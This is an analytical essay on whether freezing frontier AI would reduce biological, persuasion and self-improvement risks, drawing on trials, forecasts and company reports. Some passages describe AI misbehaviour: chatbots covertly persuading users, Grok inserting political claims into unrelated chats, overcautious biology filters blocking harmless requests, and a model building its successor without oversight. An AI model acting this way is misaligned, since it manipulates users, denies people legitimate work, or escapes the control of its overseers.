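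In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to see whether the obstacle was poor technique or bad advice. They focused on one of the core tasks, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and then join them. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested extra pieces and later used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

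Much of the failure therefore began at a computer. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but may understate how much today's models can help a beginner.

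Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a post by one of its organisers for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the post recommends repeating such trials about every six months. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. A freeze would at least let the research catch up, because the results of a year-long trial would still apply to the best models when it ended.

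### What newer models add on paper

Computer-based trials show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. They did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that beginners lose some of the benefit by misusing good answers.

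Developers run similar trials before they release a model. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in spring 2026, describes one in which participants wrote a virology protocol. They averaged 0.27 out of 1 without a model and 0.68 with Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A protocol with four critical failures probably wouldn't work, but someone with experience might spot and correct them.

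Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall short of the higher threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is also below the company's top level of biological and chemical risk. Notebookcheck describes that level as the ability to create a new deadly virus or chemical threat entirely on its own.

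The newest results come from Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a minor variation on existing work for something new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would cross it, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

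These results suggest that AI now saves skilled people a lot of time and gives beginners much of the knowledge they lack, without supplying good scientific judgement. The largest gap in the evidence concerns experts doing laboratory work, who need less help than beginners and may be the first to get enough. METR calls for pilot studies of this group, though it warns that they will be harder to design. Evidence from real misuse adds little so far. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases of risky biological research with Claude that Anthropic found and blocked. Five cases can't show how much the model would have contributed, and Gounder's main complaint is that no law required Anthropic to act.

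### Design models and DNA orders

Specialised design models are a separate source of risk. Developers train them on genetic or protein sequences, the way they train chatbots on text, and scientists use them to propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. Researchers had used AI to make new viruses by August 2026, according to *AI is now making new viruses* (Shanklin, 2026). These models don't guide users through experiments, so they mainly help people who already know how to test the proposed designs.

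General models are beginning to do related work. *Section 2* reports that, on a test of predicting what biological sequences do, Mythos Preview's average score was higher than those of three quarters of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology, though it did not consistently match the top tenth. If general models also became good at designing sequences, a single model could provide both the coaching and the design.

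Most attackers who wanted a designed sequence would have to order the DNA. Companies that make DNA can screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that design models could get around the screening. The team designed tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, and the screening programs failed to recognise many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the makers of those programs on a repair, after which the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers could only predict which ones would have been dangerous.

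This is the closest biological defence comes to fixing a software flaw. The researchers used AI to find the weakness, and the programs' makers fixed it within months. But better software doesn't help if a company doesn't use it, and Gounder points to gaps in both DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research. It is up to legislators to close those gaps, and they don't need a stronger model to do so.

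A freeze aimed at frontier language models might also not cover design models. Many need far less computing power than a frontier model, so a cap on training runs would not stop them. The MIRI proposal deliberately lets research on applications such as drug discovery continue. Screening would therefore have to keep improving during the freeze.

### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

No one can measure the chance of a biological catastrophe directly, so the available numbers are forecasts. The most useful come from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting competitions, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median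 answer was 0.3%. They then said how their answer would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

Active Site's trial led to a second survey. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 forecasters and experts before the trial's results came out, and of 65 of them again afterwards. Most had expected AI to help much more than it did, and virologists' predictions were the furthest off. The median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, even with fewer deaths.

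The table converts the yearly figures into five-year ones, assuming that the forecast for 2028 applies every year.

| Situation | Chance in a year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline in the 2025 survey | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 2.0% |
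| Second survey, after the trial | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Second survey, if a repeat trial found that AI raised success fivefold | 0.7% | 3.5% |

These figures can serve as a rough estimate of the state risk, because the danger lasts as long as people have access to the capability. A freeze would not reduce the risk to zero, since the definition includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. The risk added by AI is the difference between the rows.

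It isn't clear which row describes the present. Most respondents to the first survey thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would therefore put the risk at 1.5% a year. Yet the second survey, which began after o3's result, still produced a median of 0.3%. Perhaps forecasters take a capability less seriously once it exists and nothing terrible has happened, or perhaps they overrated the test to begin with. The middle half of initial answers in the second survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the medians are useful for comparing situations but weak evidence about the true level of risk.

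A model built on historical cases and expert estimates gives similar numbers for lone attackers. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so most of the expected harm comes from a few very large ones.

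Humanity could recover from nearly all such epidemics, so only a small part of this risk belongs in the condition for when waiting is safer. If one in fifty led to an unrecoverable catastrophe, a yearly risk of 0.7% would add only 0.014 percentage points to the yearly hazard in that condition. But which row of the table is correct matters a great deal to anyone who counts millions of deaths as a catastrophe in themselves.

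### Factories, filters and rules

In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Almost all the time in between went into testing the vaccine on people, building up production and satisfying regulators, so a model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days.

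Other defences have the same character. Barak lists early detection of viruses, rapid vaccines, better protective equipment and stricter screening of DNA orders, most of which would help against natural epidemics too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more ambitious case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He guesses that cleaner air, through filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Tests that quickly tell people they are infected could cut it by another factor of three, and a general strengthening of the immune system by 1.5. If R₀ is the number of people whom each infected person would otherwise infect, the new number is

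R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18.

An epidemic dies out when R stays below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R₀ of roughly 12 to 18, so these measures together would just about stop it.

But Buterin's factors assume that nearly everyone has the protection. Suppose each measure reaches only a random half of the places or people where it would work. Cleaner air then leaves 62.5% of transmission, testing leaves 67% of that, and stronger immunity leaves 83% of what remains. Together they cut transmission by a factor of 2.9 instead of 18. A disease with an R₀ of 3, about that of the first strain of COVID-19, would still spread slowly. Going from half coverage to full coverage would make the total reduction more than six times larger, and it requires manufacturers, electricians, building codes and public money.

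Defences don't improve just because time passes. One reply to an essay on AI and biological risk, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues that COVID-19 should have led to active air filtering and sewage monitoring for new germs, but mostly didn't. It also argues that the United States is now less prepared than before the pandemic, because health agencies have lost money and public trust. If governments acted during a freeze as they did after 2020, the freeze would add very little safety.

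Safeguards on the models themselves are quicker to build. Anthropic offers its latest model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biological safeguards and is available to everyone, while biomedical organisations must apply to use the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Strict filters also obstruct honest scientists. In August, Anthropic made an earlier version, Fable 5, block about 85% fewer biology requests because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless (*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin, 2026). The model still refused work in virology and toxicology.

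Newer models may also be harder to trick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused prompts designed to extract forbidden help, including help with biology, far more often than its predecessors did. The comparison slightly favours Astra because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models. Better resistance is a benefit of continued development, but companies could probably retrain existing models in much the same way if a freeze allowed it.

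Safeguards work only while a company controls the model. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the 2025 survey depended on the assumption that the law required frontier models' parameters to be kept private. Because open-weight models keep improving, Barak treats refusals as a way to "buy time" for vaccines, detection and screening. That time would still run out under a freeze that applied only to the leading companies.

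### Whether AI makes things worse before it makes them better

Some people argue that we should address biological risk by building advanced AI sooner. In *Superintelligence*, a well-known source for this view, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should ideally arrive before other very dangerous technologies, because it could reduce their risks, while they would do little to make it safe. He later made a similar argument using a comparison with risky surgery.

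Michael Dickens, who wrote the essay on AI and biological risk, thinks this gets the order of events wrong. He argues that AI speeds up science, and that a better understanding of biology will eventually show people how to make a germ that could kill everyone, even if every model refuses to help with weapons. He sees no way to advance biology while keeping only the dangerous parts unknown. He believes humanity has almost no ability to build such a germ today and would probably gain it within a century. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, the ability would arrive by 2036, and legislators would have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

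According to Dickens, AI could remove this danger only by becoming powerful enough to control what everyone does with biology, either on its own or for a government. He would not call either outcome happy. In his view, the period of high biological risk lasts from when AI can accelerate biology until it can prevent all misuse. He warns that shortening this period would leave less time to make the AI itself safe.

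One commenter objects that Dickens assumes AI will accelerate biological research but not the means of managing it. Another suggests steering AI towards defensive uses, such as watching for new diseases and suspicious purchases. This could buy time, but many companies and countries would have to stick to the same choices about what to accelerate. A third guesses that some states have long been able to build a world-ending germ but have had no reason to. If that is right, faster science adds less new danger than Dickens thinks, and the main worry becomes small groups that do want mass death, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked Tokyo's underground railway with nerve gas in 1995.

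Buterin's essay supports Bostrom less than it first seems to. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a hostile AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker superhuman powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by then, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. But this reply assumes that AI has already transformed manufacturing. Buterin concedes that many of his measures would be hard to deploy quickly in today's world. He also thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in thirty.

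So Dickens and Buterin disagree about how good defence can eventually become, and much less about whether extra time would help. Dickens is more persuasive about the next few years, because constructing buildings and running clinical trials takes time however fast the science moves. Biology therefore resembles the case in which a dangerous technology speeds up and protection doesn't. Bostrom's argument is about a later stage and depends on superintelligence turning out well.

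### Why a freeze may help more here

In cybersecurity, a stronger model could write patches that maintainers trust, easing the shortage of people who repair software. Defensive work in biology is mostly physical or legal, and existing models can already do much of the paperwork and design. But attackers lack sound judgement about what will work, which a stronger model might supply. A freeze would therefore withhold more from attackers than from defenders, especially if it began before any model could replace the rare experts who might develop a new weapon.

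This calculation is only an illustration because it mixes the two surveys. It assumes a risk of 0.7% a year with frozen models and 1.5% with stronger ones. If governments needed ten years to put good defences in place during a freeze, the cumulative hazard would be 0.07. Continued scaling would match that only if governments put the same defences in place in about 4.7 years (0.07/0.015). Stronger AI would therefore have to more than halve the time that construction, trials and legislation take.

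More capable AI could speed up the slowest parts of defence if models could predict a vaccine's safety well enough for regulators to accept much smaller trials, or if robots could build factories and fit filters quickly. The 1.5% figure could also be too high. With good safeguards and compulsory screening, the experts put the risk at 0.4%, even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That is lower than the 0.7% assumed for the freeze. On these figures, the precautions would reduce risk at least as much as freezing AI, but they depend on keeping the weights of powerful models private.

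A repeat of Active Site's trial could also weaken the case for a freeze. If beginners with the open-weight models of 2026 succeeded several times as often as beginners with only the internet, those models could already raise beginners to the level of competent amateurs, and a freeze couldn't undo that. A freeze would still delay help with new weapons. But it would be more urgent to pass the screening laws and install the air filters, because anyone could already download a model that helps with known diseases.

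## Persuasion, deception and public knowledge

Someone who wants to mislead the public needs only believable material and an audience, and AI makes the material cheap to produce. Epistemic risk is the danger that people become less able to form true beliefs and make decisions together. AI can add to this risk by talking people into a view in conversation, or by helping someone fabricate evidence and invent identities. It can also cause a general loss of trust, in which people who have seen too many fakes stop believing genuine evidence.

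### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The model had instructions to persuade each person of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

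Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was slow. Multiplying a model's training computation by k added about

1.59 × log₁₀(k)

points, so a tenfold increase added 1.6 points and a hundredfold increase would add 3.2. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, there was no reliable link with size at all. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. By the formula, size alone would need about 160 times the computation to produce that gain.

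Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 versions of each reply, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The reward model was itself a modified GPT-4o, but open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-4o, so a propagandist could now do the same without using OpenAI's services.

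| Method | Gain in points | Available during a freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.6 | No |
| A hundred times the training computation | 3.2 | No |
| The newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Depends on the rules for existing models |
| A reward model that picks replies (open models) | 2.3 | Yes |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | Yes |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 | Yes |

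The only thing a freeze would clearly block is an increase in computation. It could also prevent another jump like GPT-4o's if it limited how much companies may retrain their existing models. But training on 56,283 conversations takes very little computation, almost certainly far less than the amount at which inspectors would intervene under MIRI's proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination they tested of methods already available in May 2025 would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

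Facts worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models seemed to run out of accurate claims to make. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves didn't seem to help, since telling a large Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

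In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied persuasion in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The model was much less persuasive when the researchers forbade it to make factual claims, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

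### Newer models against advertisements and debaters

Research on later models attributes more of their persuasiveness to general capability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on two issues with 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper state college tuition, a conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier work had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and such videos. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

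Their results fit that explanation only partly. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in their second experiment, though Epoch AI estimates that it took an enormous amount of computation to train. The best and worst models were about 7 points apart. Changing one instruction made a bigger difference to GPT-5, which moved people by 20 points when simply told to persuade and by 11 when told to use information. The instruction that worked best in the British experiments therefore made GPT-5 less persuasive, so a propagandist would have to test instructions for each model, which costs far less than training a new one.

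More capable models are probably somewhat more persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot that compared Claude Sonnet 5 with DeepSeek V3.2, an older open-weight model. Claude moved people's views by 0.82 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely views vary within a group) and DeepSeek by 0.56. If capability explains the difference, a freeze would prevent further gains of this kind, but the weaker model's effect was already large.

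Models can also be more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

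The AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A freeze would not remove that advantage, because existing models already write this fast.

### From a survey to an election

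People in these studies had agreed to discuss politics, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The effect on an ordinary voter is therefore uncertain.

Velez and colleagues tested how a chatbot affects people's views when they haven't asked for a debate. They built a chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some users had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

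Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote, the hidden persuasion would change the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation by about 21. The chatbot found a chance to make its argument in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it. Even among those who did, views moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations, presumably because a sentence or two in passing is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

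Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Bluntness makes this reaction worse, as xAI found in May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained. They didn't post-train it for persuasion or feed it slanted sources, which a determined company might do.

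The effect on an election depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation, how far it moves them, and how much of the change lasts until they vote:

change in the vote = reach × immediate effect × share that lasts.

If a third of the 21-point effect lasts, such conversations with 1% of voters would move the result by 0.07 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. Reaching 20% of voters would move it by 1.4 points, enough to decide many elections. Changing people's minds about real candidates would probably be harder than changing their minds about a policy few have thought about, and rival campaigns could use the same tools and cancel part of the effect.

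So reach matters at least as much as skill, and it could grow during a freeze as more people turn to existing models for advice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. Even at that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks. But people who already follow politics probably have most of these conversations, and they are the hardest to persuade.

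### What influence operations have achieved

Outsiders who can't change a popular chatbot's instructions have to find their own audience. When OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations, its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped such groups produce more content and translate it, but not distribute it. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that none of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for one that leads to a policy response or violence.

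In October 2026 OpenAI described two more successful operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It rated the Russian one at 5, its highest rating for any operation so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They also posed as an education authority in Peru and claimed to have tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's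 supporters from entering the country.

AI contributed surprisingly little to the Russian campaign. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors and made only a minority of their material with it. They also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their accounts of success are unreliable. The reaction in Poland came from an old trick, using a false identity to exploit an existing quarrel.

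Iranian operators had more success with the technology. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The same operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but these drew little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

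Overall, OpenAI judged that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". But it can see only the groups that use its models, and the most capable groups may avoid them. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* recounts that OpenAI's February report described operators who continued with other tools when its models refused to help. A freeze wouldn't remove those tools. Existing models write well enough for their text to pass for a journalist's work, and open-weight models do so without supervision.

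Stronger models could still change the work that people now do by hand. An agent that kept hundreds of false identities consistent for months, made friends with editors and learned which stories they accepted would give a small group the reach of a large organisation. There are early signs of this in fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam in which people and an automated chatbot shared the work of deceiving young Indonesian men. The possibility of more capable agents is probably the best argument in this field for a freeze, though more patient use of existing agents might achieve much of the same effect.

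### Fakes, trust and proof of origin

Forged recordings can do harm even when they fool nobody, because they give people reason to doubt genuine ones. If viewers can't tell forged recordings of politicians from genuine ones but know that one in a hundred is forged, they can be 99% sure that any recording they see is genuine. If they know that half are forged, they can be only 50% sure, and a politician filmed taking a bribe can plausibly call the film a fake. The persuasion experiments don't measure this damage, because they record people's opinions on an issue and not whether people still trust evidence.

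One remedy is content provenance, a record of where a picture, recording or document came from. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. AI companies can also put a watermark in their models' output, a pattern that people don't notice but software can detect.

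Watermarks are weaker than signatures because users of open-weight models can leave them out. Signatures help honest sources prove that they made a file, but only if camera makers include them, websites keep them when people upload files, and viewers learn to look for them. A signature shows only who made a file, so it can't stop someone from staging a scene or lying on camera. Signatures can also be unreliable because of flaws in the software behind them, like the one in wolfSSL.

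None of this requires a stronger model. A phone call to the education authority would have exposed the Russians' fake in Peru, while better detection of AI-written text would have done little. The Iranian articles would have been harder to place if editors had asked new contributors to appear on a video call, a check that could remain useful at least until live video becomes easy to fake too.

### Correcting false beliefs

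Chatbots can also talk people out of falsehoods. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an early example in 2024, so the method doesn't depend on the newest models. But in other experiments, chatbots have persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. Believers also have to agree to the conversation, which is the same obstacle that made hidden persuasion so weak.

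Existing models can check facts in bulk. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample that professional fact-checkers also rated, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A news organisation or social network could do this today. It would be harder to show people the ratings before they share a claim, and to convince them that the ratings are right.

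More capable models could still make chatbots more truthful. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate. But companies' choices could outweigh that advantage. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a tiny Llama model, while the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points more accurate. Training open models on earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points without making them less persuasive. A freeze that allowed this kind of retraining would leave a good deal of room to improve accuracy.

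Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly put the same questions to popular chatbots and look for political changes in the answers. A company can't covertly persuade millions of people through its chatbot without signs of it appearing in the answers, so these audits should catch large efforts. They would miss a private bot that talks to people on a messaging app.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes that people have an AI that runs on their own device, acts only in their interest, and warns them about scams and manipulation. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Such an assistant works best if the persuader's model isn't far ahead of it. A freeze would let ordinary people's assistants catch up with the most persuasive models, which is an advantage if people install them, whereas in cybersecurity a freeze lets attackers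 catch up with the best models. Buterin thinks it would be hard to get assistants to everyone quickly and suggests starting with politicians and officials.

### Damage that has no date

A hazard rate describes the chance of a sudden event, but public knowledge may decline a little each year without any single catastrophe. An estimate that counts only sudden catastrophes would put the risk of such a decline at zero. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the most likely way is a "hot mess" of many harms with no single cause.

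Slow damage behaves more like pollution in a lake. Suppose AI adds a points of damage a year on some scale of public trust, and society repairs a share ρ (rho) of the existing damage each year. If both stay constant, the damage levels off at

a / ρ.

With invented values of 2 points of new damage a year and 10% of the total repaired annually, the damage reaches about 8 points after five years and eventually levels off near 20. If the new damage grows by 20% a year, the total is about 13 points after five years and keeps rising.

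A freeze would keep the five-year figure near 8 if new damage grows because models improve, but it would change almost nothing if the growth comes from more people using existing models to deceive others. The persuasion experiments and the operations of 2026 both suggest that use and distribution account for more of the danger than model size does. With or without a freeze, doubling the rate of repair would lower the five-year figure from 8 to about 7 and halve the level at which the damage settles.

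A decline in trust can also raise the chance of sudden disasters. People who distrust health agencies are less likely to follow their advice in an epidemic, and voters who can't agree on what AI systems have done will find it harder to agree on rules for them. Covert campaigns have already entered the debate about AI. In June 2026, OpenAI, which has a large stake in that debate, reported that accounts probably based in China had used ChatGPT to write comments blaming AI data centres for families' higher electricity bills. Readers had no easy way to tell whether such a comment came from a worried neighbour or a foreign operator.

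## AI that speeds up AI research

The faster AI advances, the less time society has to prepare for the next dangerous capability, and AI now does some of the work that drives those advances. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help more. If this process is speeding up, defenders will have less time between one capability and the next than past experience suggests.

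### From writing code to building a successor

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad range of activities. At the mild end, companies have for years used AI to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently and to write code that filters training data. At the far end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human help, and the successor would build the next, until nobody understood the result. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon and that any company would be unwise to let it.

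Lifland uses two milestones for future AI progress. A superhuman AI researcher would match the best human researchers and could take over AI research completely. A top-expert-dominating AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

### Why the loop can speed up or fade

A more capable model helps researchers find better training methods sooner by writing code, running experiments and analysing results faster. Those methods produce a stronger model from the same chips, and that model speeds up the next round of research.

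Several things limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works, and tests need chips. Some tests also take a long time, since the result of a month-long training run isn't available after a week. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that captures the need for chips:

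software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by both people and AI, and research compute means the chips that run experiments. If AI doubles the labour while research compute stays the same, research goes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The loop then accelerates if the next improvement is less than 1.46 times as hard as the last one, but an improvement harder than that takes longer despite the added labour.

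The table uses invented numbers to show five equal steps in capability, assuming that the first takes a year and that each step doubles the labour available for the next.

| Case | Months for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each step 1.2 times as hard, same chips | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6, 5.4 | 42 |
| Each step 1.7 times as hard, same chips | 12, 13.9, 16.2, 18.8, 21.8 | 83 |
| Each step 1.7 times as hard, research chips double every step | 12, 10.2, 8.7, 7.4, 6.3 | 45 |

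In the top row, the steps shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about five and a half years. Some limit, such as the time experiments take, would stop the process before then. The other two rows differ only in the supply of chips, and that difference is enough to make the loop speed up instead of fading. But no company could keep doubling its chips as the steps got shorter, because factories can't build them that fast.

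Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods come only from experiments, which need computing power, so in its model halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model's assumption rules out the possibility that worries people most, a loop in which AI keeps improving its own software without more computing power.

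### The acceleration at Anthropic

Staff from the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. (R&D is research and development.)

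Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

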